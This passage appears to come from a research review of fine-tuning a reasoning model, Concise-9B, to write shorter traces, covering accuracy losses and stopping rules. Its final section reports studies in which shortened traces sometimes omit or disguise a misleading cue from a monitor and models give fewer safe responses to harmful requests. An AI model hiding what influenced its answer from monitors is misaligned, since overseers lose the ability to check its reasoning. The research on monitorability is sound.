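| Stop where the answer settles, with hindsight | 0.44 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Stop after three matching answers | 0.45 | −9.2 | 0.56 | −2.4 |
| Stop after two matching answers | 0.30 | −13.7 | 0.40 | −4.5 |
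| Concise-9B, with no stopping rule | 0.69 | −0.3 | 0.67 | 0.0 |

Applying the three-answer rule to Concise-9B itself cost 6.7 and 1.5 points.

The rules also save more tokens than training does, so the table doesn't compare them at equal length. When the savings are matched, training is still clearly better on both the hard problems and the confirmation set. Applying the three-answer rule to a random 56% of the hard problems, and letting the model finish the rest, would save as many tokens as training but lose about 5 points. The same calculation on the confirmation set gives a loss of about 1.8 points.

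This is probably because the rule uses only the answers, while the model can use everything it has written. Three identical answers look the same whether the model has checked its work or is about to try a case it overlooked. The training examples all ended with a correct answer, at different lengths for different problems, so the model could learn which kinds of text make it safe to stop.

A stopping rule with better information might lose less. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations and stopped the model when the probe was confident enough. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the method requires access to the model's internals. Still, the poor results above are evidence only against rules based on matching answers.

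Forced answers worked better for deciding when to try a problem again. Lorup accepted a finished trace if its last two forced answers matched its final answer. Otherwise, Lorup sampled a second trace, and then a third if the first two disagreed. With Concise-9B on the confirmation set, this method solved 1,979 of 2,310 problems. Sampling at least two traces for every problem solved 1,984 but used about 50% more tokens. A single trace solved 1,967, so the gain from sampling more was small.

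### Losses on long problems

Raising the limit of 32,000 tokens revealed a loss of accuracy on the hard set. There, 213 of the original model's traces had reached the limit, compared with 93 of Concise-9B's. When Lorup let these traces continue to 80,000 tokens, the original model solved 32 more problems and Concise-9B solved 11 more. This widened the gap between them from 4 problems to 25, or about 2 points. The 95% interval for the wider gap is 1 to 49 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

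Contest mathematics accounted for 15 of the 25 problems. Concise-9B had been 3 ahead there with the lower limit. With the higher limit it lost 5.4 points, which barely shows in the average over all 8,983 problems.

Sampling more traces didn't recover the loss. With a majority vote over up to four traces per problem, Concise-9B still solved 20 fewer hard problems.

The training data may explain this. The original model averaged 26,900 tokens on contest problems, but no training example was longer than 8,000, so the thousands of solutions the model trained on included no long searches that eventually succeeded. If this is the cause, including some long correct solutions to the hardest problems might help, much as NovaSky's extra pairs restored accuracy on hard problems. No one has tried this with the current recipe.

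Accuracy also fell on GPQA Diamond, from 82.1% to 80.3%, even though the training set included other GPQA questions. The difference is fewer than four questions out of 198, but the scores average eight attempts per question, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

### Why this recipe saved more than one round of SFT

In two of the three earlier tests, one round of SFT on short correct samples barely shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions, and in the third it damaged the model. Lorup used the same loss function and shortened solutions a lot with almost no drop in performance. The paper has no experiments that isolate the reason for this difference, so the explanations below are inferences.

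Stricter selection doesn't explain the difference in savings. Chen and colleagues selected more strictly, yet their SFT run saved almost no tokens. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the shortest of ten samples, which they used, is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, while the two shortest of four are on average about 0.7 below it.

The 8,000-token limit probably accounted for much of the selection. On ordinary MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.5-9B's traces were longer than that. The limit removed these traces from the training data before anyone compared lengths, along with any problems the model couldn't solve within the limit. The 3,500-token limit in on-policy SFT worked similarly.

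The second round may also have helped, because its samples came from a model that already wrote less. The number of ordinary solutions that passed the filter rose from 3,833 in the first round to 4,273 in the second, which suggests that the first round made more traces fit under the limit. But Lorup reports test results only for the model after the second round, so it is unknown how much each round contributed.

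The third candidate is the model itself. Lorup used the same problems, limit and number of rounds on Olmo-3-7B-Think, but the training cut its token use by only 1% to 4% and didn't measurably change its accuracy. So two rounds and a limit of 8,000 tokens aren't enough on their own. On Qwen3.5-4B, where Lorup had developed the recipe, the token ratio was 0.57 on the 498-problem test.

Lorup suggests that Olmo was already terse. It averaged 9,800 tokens on that test, the same as Concise-9B after training, while the original Qwen models averaged 16,000 and 18,200. The limit would also have excluded fewer of its traces.

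But Olmo can write much less than it does. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shortened Olmo's traces by 29% to about 70% with reinforcement learning. Olmo's samples may not vary enough for selection to work. The recommended sampling temperature is 0.6 for Olmo and 1.0 for the Qwen models, and a lower temperature makes samples more alike. Measuring how much the lengths of Olmo's samples vary would be a simple way to test this explanation.

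These results come from a preprint by a single author, who ran each round of training once. The intervals show how much the results might change with other problems, but not with another training run. The paper also doesn't compare Concise-9B with a prompt for brevity, preference training or reinforcement learning on the same model. An instruction to be concise might have produced some of the same savings on Qwen3.5-9B without any fine-tuning.

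### Are shorter traces harder to monitor?

Developers and researchers also read traces to see why a model acted as it did, often using a second model as a monitor. No published study appears to have tested directly whether shortest-correct fine-tuning makes traces less useful for this. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning that rewards brevity.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Olmo and two Qwen3 models with three such methods, including the length reward from Kimi k1.5, and ran two kinds of test. In one, they added a misleading cue to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a certain wrong answer. A monitor then read only the trace and judged whether the cue had changed the model's answer. Most of the trained models scored at most 0.1 lower than the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the strictest length target lowered the score further, by more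 than 0.2 for all three models. Some of those traces no longer mentioned the cue, while others presented it as support for a medical argument. In a similar test with cues about a user's preferences, traces that were 70% shorter still revealed the cue's influence.

The drop depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces than on how long they were afterward. Training shortened Concise-9B's traces by about a third, which is mild by this standard and somewhat reassuring.

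The other test measured how much a trace helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. The traces became less useful in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, so even an accurate account of one answer was less help in predicting the next. But the Kimi reward made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

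In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether traces were understandable and contained all the reasoning behind the answer. After 200 steps of training with a length penalty, GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training, which rewarded traces for being informative about the output, recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. The scores are a model's ratings of the text, so the drop doesn't show that a monitor would miss more misbehavior.

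Length can also hinder monitoring. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces make oversight harder for weaker models and tiring for human readers. Removing thousands of tokens of repeated checks could therefore help a monitor, as long as the remaining text still includes whatever influenced the answer.

Shortening can change behavior that accuracy and monitoring tests don't cover. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of safe responses that models gave to 400 harmful requests. That share fell from 64.2% to 54.2% for QwQ-32B-Preview after shortening with O1-Pruner, and from 68.8% to 58.8% for Qwen3-8B after training to follow a length target. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise, without training, also lowered its share, to 63.0%. Lorup didn't test Concise-9B on harmful requests.
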